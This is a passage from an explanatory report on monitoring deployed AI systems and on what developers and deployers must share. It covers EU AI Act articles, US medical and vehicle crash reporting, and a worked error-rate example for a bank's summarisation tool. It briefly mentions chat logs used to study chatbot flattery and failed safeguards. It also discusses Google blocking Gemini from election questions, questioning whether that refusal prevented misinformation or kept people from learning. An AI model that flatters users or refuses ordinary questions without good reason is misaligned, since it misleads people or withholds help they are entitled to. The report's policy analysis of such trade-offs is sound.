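In Google's published example, the software only sorts Recorder transcripts by topic, which is easier than grading a model's mistakes. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more ambitious use. OpenAI's strongest models answer customers' prompts inside isolated hardware that customers can verify. OpenAI is still testing this system with a small group, and the system protects the content of requests but doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

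The same hardware could in principle extend deployment simulation to business customers, whose conversations OpenAI had to leave out of its forecasts. A bank, for example, could supply last month's prompts and OpenAI could supply its next model, and neither would see the other's input. At Fable 5's prices, replaying 10,000 prompts of 50,000 tokens with replies of 500 tokens would cost about $5,250, plus a similar amount for grading. The forecast would be based on the bank's own documents and questions, and the bank could see it before deciding whether to switch models.

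Secure hardware makes repairs harder. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of system, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining problems. Every change to the grader changes its fingerprint, so the bank has to approve it again. If the results looked wrong, the developer's engineers could not open the conversations to find out why. Anthropic's engineers faced a milder version of this problem when they traced the 2025 faults in Claude.

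The hardware also has known weaknesses, so a bank has to trust the chip's manufacturer and install security fixes promptly. The hardware cannot show whether the grader's judgments are correct, so the bank's staff still have to compare several hundred summaries with the prospectuses.

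## What should developers and deployers have to tell each other?

A bank that runs a developer's grader on its own records usually has no duty to send the developer the results. What the two tell each other depends mostly on their contract rather than on the law.

Deployers need to tell developers how people use the system, how often it fails and, ideally, what happened to the people affected. Developers need to tell deployers which cases the test covered, which groups the system serves badly and when an update changes the system. Governments and researchers need information from both. A vendor may know that hundreds of hospitals use its model without knowing how well it works there, while each hospital knows only its own results.

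### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on what developers and deployers must tell each other, mainly for high-risk systems. These include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or identifies people by their faces, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. A bank's tool for summarising research probably isn't high-risk.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for post-market monitoring, which means "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, so deployers may have no duty to hand over the data that the developer must collect.

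The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the developer's instructions for use and to inform the developer "where relevant". The deployer must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, but the article does not require it to send them to the developer. A developer that wants regular error counts could ask for them in the contract. It could also specify in the instructions which failures to count and how, though it is unclear how far a regulator would hold deployers to detailed instructions.

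Some deployers have to share even less. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance, which mainly concern the bank's own controls. Police forces do not have to give developers sensitive operational data, so a vendor of face-search software may never learn which searches went wrong. Police must still send regulators annual reports on their use of face recognition on recorded footage.

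Most of these duties have yet to take effect. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement*, amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission originally had to adopt detailed rules with a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, which could leave vendors of hiring software only three months to adapt.

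#### Serious incidents

The Act has stricter rules for serious incidents, such as a death or an infringement of fundamental rights. The deployer must inform the developer "immediately", which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The developer must then report to the authorities within 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or certain other very serious incidents, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. The deadline can run from when the deployer learns of the incident, so an employer that waits a week to tell its vendor may use up almost half of the 15 days.

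For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, because other rules already cover injuries and deaths. A missed case of sepsis would therefore go through the medical-device reporting system, if anyone reported it. Ordinary mistakes mostly fall outside the incident rules. If an update raised the share of summaries with a wrong figure from 4% to 8%, the deployer might have no serious incident to report, although the developer would badly need to know.

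#### What the developer must disclose

Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. This would help an employer decide what to check among its own applicants. An amendment to Article 25 covers companies that turn somebody else's system into a high-risk one. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the original developer must tell such a company about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

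The amendments also limit how developers and deployers can study results by group. Either may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to look for bias, but it may not give any other party access to the data. An employer could calculate its hiring tool's results by ethnicity, but it could not use this provision to send the vendor a list of applicants with their ethnicities. It could presumably send totals for each group, if no group was so small that its total could identify someone.

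#### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template follows the code of practice, which developers can choose to sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign commit to monitoring their models after release and making it easier for customers and users to report incidents.

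The code binds the developers that sign it but not their customers, so a company that uses a model under zero data retention can withhold its ordinary error rate. The developer can track only the incidents that someone reports to it.

### US health care

American hospitals already have to report some medical device failures. If a device may have contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, the hospital must normally tell the manufacturer. These rules work best when staff notice that something has gone wrong, and an alert that fails to go off for a patient with sepsis is harder to notice than a broken pump. Epic's first sepsis model also reached hospitals without FDA review.

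In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. Its questions included which data hospitals and manufacturers could use, how they detect a decline in performance and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties, so hospitals still did not have to share their records of ordinary errors.

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required vendors of certified patient-record software to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they offered with it. The 31 required items included details of the training data, results from outside tests and checks for fairness. A hospital could use this information to see whether a vendor had tested a model on patients like its own. The rule did not require hospitals to send any results back.

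In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. Hospitals can require the same information in their purchasing contracts, regardless of the federal rules.

### Proposals for governments and researchers

Stein and colleagues want governments to request data from each part of the supply chain and connect it with reports of harm. Companies that host models would report how much each industry uses them, and application developers would report what people use them for. For instance, the usage data might show that many employers rely on the same few models to screen CVs. Regulators could then check those models for discrimination first, because bias in one model could affect applicants at many employers.

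Their list of possible data points includes the drawbacks of each. The table shows some of them.

| Data | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use by industry | Find sectors that depend on a few models | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Purpose of requests | Decide which uses to regulate first | May be commercially sensitive |
| Chat logs shared with consent | Study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy risks, and unrepresentative users |
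| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and test safeguards | Companies may look less hard for misuse |
| Incident reports | Prevent repeated failures | Cost, and disputes over what counts as an incident |

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start with a few data points and revise their requests as they learn which are useful. A regulator that asked for everything at once might get more data than it could analyse. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless the incentives are right.

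*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-rights organisation, focuses on access for researchers. Nicholas argues that policymakers cannot weigh harms sensibly without knowing how people use chatbots. For example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections shortly after researchers found that chatbots often answered them incorrectly. Without knowing how many people asked such questions, nobody could judge whether the block did more to prevent misinformation than to keep people from learning.

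Nicholas proposes three routes: users donate their conversations, companies publish statistics about use, or companies give researchers access to the data, possibly by running analyses for them. However, donors may be unusual, companies may publish what flatters them, and direct access endangers privacy. Even complete logs leave out context. A chatbot's log may look the same whether an email demanding an unpaid sum is part of a fraud or an awkward message to a friend.

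When Nicholas wrote in 2024, no major AI company was publicly known to have given outside researchers its usage data. Anthropic's 2026 pilot has since tested a version of the third route. Nicholas also argues that companies should protect users' privacy but should not be able to approve or block findings that might embarrass them.

The most recent of these reports, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), comes from NIST, the US standards agency. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six subjects: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. The difference between a test result and the failure rate in use falls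 mostly under the first subject.

Rao and colleagues mainly document problems and do not set a standard. Workshop participants said they lacked agreed baselines, reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and guidance on whom to tell about a failure. Some felt that incident monitoring relied too heavily on news coverage. Others noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and one said that approval for a field study could take months even when the study was exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. The report also cites Pratt and Tanjaya, who found that promises of privacy to business customers can prevent developers from sharing information.

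These proposals would help governments and researchers more than they would help a developer find out how often its model misreads a bank's documents. Nicholas leaves out products sold to businesses because they raise additional trade-secret problems.

### A minimal exchange

A deployer could tell the developer a lot without handing over any conversations. It could report its mix of uses, the total number of uses, the failures found by a grader that both sides have agreed on, the results by group, and the model version.

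Suppose a developer sells a tool that summarises documents. In the developer's test, 2% of summaries of short documents and 8% of summaries of long ones contained an error. Short documents made up 80% of the test, so the overall error rate was 3.2%. A bank uses the tool for a month and reports the figures in the table. The bank's staff checked the grader's findings, including a sample of the summaries it did not flag, so assume for simplicity that the error counts are right.

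| Item | The bank's report | What an evaluator can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of uses | 40% short documents, 60% long | Expected error rate: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.6% |
| Total number of uses | 50,000 summaries | About 2,800 expected errors in the month |
| Failures found by the shared grader | 150 in a random sample of 2,000 | Actual error rate: 7.5%, or about 3,750 errors in the month |
| Results by group | 88 errors in 1,600 English summaries, 62 in 400 German ones | Error rates of 5.5% and 15.5% |
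| Model version | The same version all month | Which version the rates describe |

The bank's error rate is 4.3 percentage points higher than the developer's. The mix of uses accounts for 2.4 of these points, the difference between 3.2% and 5.6%. The other 1.9 points must have another cause, probably not chance, because the bank's true rate is probably between 6.3% and 8.7%.

The results by language suggest that the problem is with the German documents. If the English and German documents are about equally long, the tool's error rate matches the developer's prediction on the English ones and is nearly three times the prediction on the German ones. The developer can now write German test cases without seeing the bank's documents. If the German documents are mostly long prospectuses, length could explain some of the gap, so the bank should report errors by both length and language if it has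 enough cases.

The developer needs the total to know how many people the errors affect and how much weight to give the bank in an average across customers. It also needs the version, or it could mistake the effect of an update for a difference between customers. If the error rate was 7.5% in the first half of a month and 4.5% after an update, a report for the whole month would give 6%, which was not the rate for either version. The version record should include the standing instructions and settings as well as the model, since changes to instructions and settings contributed to Claude Code's decline in 2026.

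In return, the developer would have to give the bank the error rate for each kind of document and the number tested, which the bank needs for the first calculation in the table. If the developer had tested 12 German documents and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 22%. A bank that knew only 12 had been tested would know to check German documents itself, which it would have no reason to do if it saw only the overall error rate of 3.2%.

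These reports would become more useful as more deployers sent them. With results from 20 banks, the developer could tell the twenty-first what range of error rates to expect. Researchers can now give a rough range for the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

The five items do not include outcomes, because many deployers don't record them in a form they could link to the tool. A hospital often could, so it might also report how many flagged patients developed sepsis and how many patients with sepsis the model never flagged.

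### Crash reports without mileage

In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. They did not have to report how much people used the systems. In the first figures NHTSA published, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes with driver-assistance systems, and Honda for 90.

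These numbers do not show that Tesla's system was more dangerous. The order did not require companies to report the miles driven with the systems on, and Tesla had a large number of cars with such a system on the road. If one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million, their rates are 2 and 10 crashes per million miles, so the company with fewer reports has the worse record.

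Companies also differed in how they learned of crashes. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some other carmakers relied more on customers' complaints. A company that collects more data will report more crashes even if its cars crash no more often. Likewise, an AI developer that keeps its users' chats will probably find more incidents than one that sells mostly under zero data retention, and a regulator that only counted reports would in effect penalise the first developer for keeping chats.

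Reports without mileage can still reveal that a particular failure is possible, and several similar reports can justify an investigation.

A legal duty does not guarantee a complete report either. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could discover the omission because there was video of the crash, which happened on a public street. It would be harder to detect that an AI developer had left out something that happened in a private conversation.

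Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities. Mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, because a mile on an empty motorway is safer than one in a crowded city. For an AI system, the total number of uses corresponds to mileage, and the mix of uses corresponds to the type of road. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires neither in an incident report, so no one can tell from the reports alone which of two hiring tools causes more harm per applicant.

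### Objections to sharing

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing conversations but a weaker one to sharing totals, though small totals can still identify people. If a hospital reports that the model missed one of its two Somali-speaking patients with sepsis, staff and relatives may know who that was. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning by Chan and colleagues that the times and details in an incident report could help an outsider identify a user. The hospital can combine several months of data or leave out very small groups, but the evaluator then learns nothing about the patients whom the developer's test was most likely to have missed.

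Companies also worry about trade secrets. Nicholas cites researchers who trained a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The model cost $300 to train and reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. A competitor could not do this with a table of error rates. But a customer's mix of uses may reveal its plans, for instance if a drug company suddenly asks many more questions about one disease. Reporting only broad categories would reduce this risk, as would sending the figures to a neutral body that published only the range across customers. Stein and colleagues argue that some publicity could increase competition, and that regulators who promise companies full confidentiality may face conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

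Deployers may fear liability for what they learn. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious enough risk must inform the developer and the authorities and stop using the system. An employer that never checks its hiring tool is less likely to discover such a risk, so the rule may discourage the careful monitoring it depends on. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report statistics on misuse could similarly give them an incentive to detect less of it.

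One partial answer is to make clear that reporting a failure is not an admission of fault. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission takes this view of reports on general-purpose models. But a report could still lead an injured person's lawyer to the evidence. It might be more effective to require every deployer to check a set number of cases and report that number along with any failures. Developers could then distinguish a deployer that found no errors in 20 cases from one that found none in 2,000.

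Small deployers are the least able to afford checking and may have nobody qualified to do it. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned the expense of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring experts, and one pointed out that developers have no incentive to build monitoring tools unless customers will pay for them. The developer could pay for the grader and supply the software, since it benefits from every customer's results. A small deployer might then have to check only 100 cases. If it found 5 errors, its error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. But if 30 such deployers together found 150 errors in 3,000 cases, the developer would know that the average rate among them was probably between about 4% and 6%.

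Deployers and developers that volunteer their data may also be unrepresentative. Stein and colleagues warn that companies on good terms with a government may share the most information with it.

Compulsory reporting avoids this bias, and it has precedents. Stein and colleagues cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. New York City's rules on pooled hiring audits also usually require employers to contribute their own data.

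A developer could get much of the same benefit through its contracts, without waiting for a law. If it had 400 business customers, it could pick 20 at random each month and ask only those for the five items. Each customer would report once every 20 months on average, so even a small one could probably manage it. The estimate would be free of volunteer bias as long as nearly all the chosen customers replied. If only half did, the developer would again have to guess how the other half differed, but it would know how many were missing.
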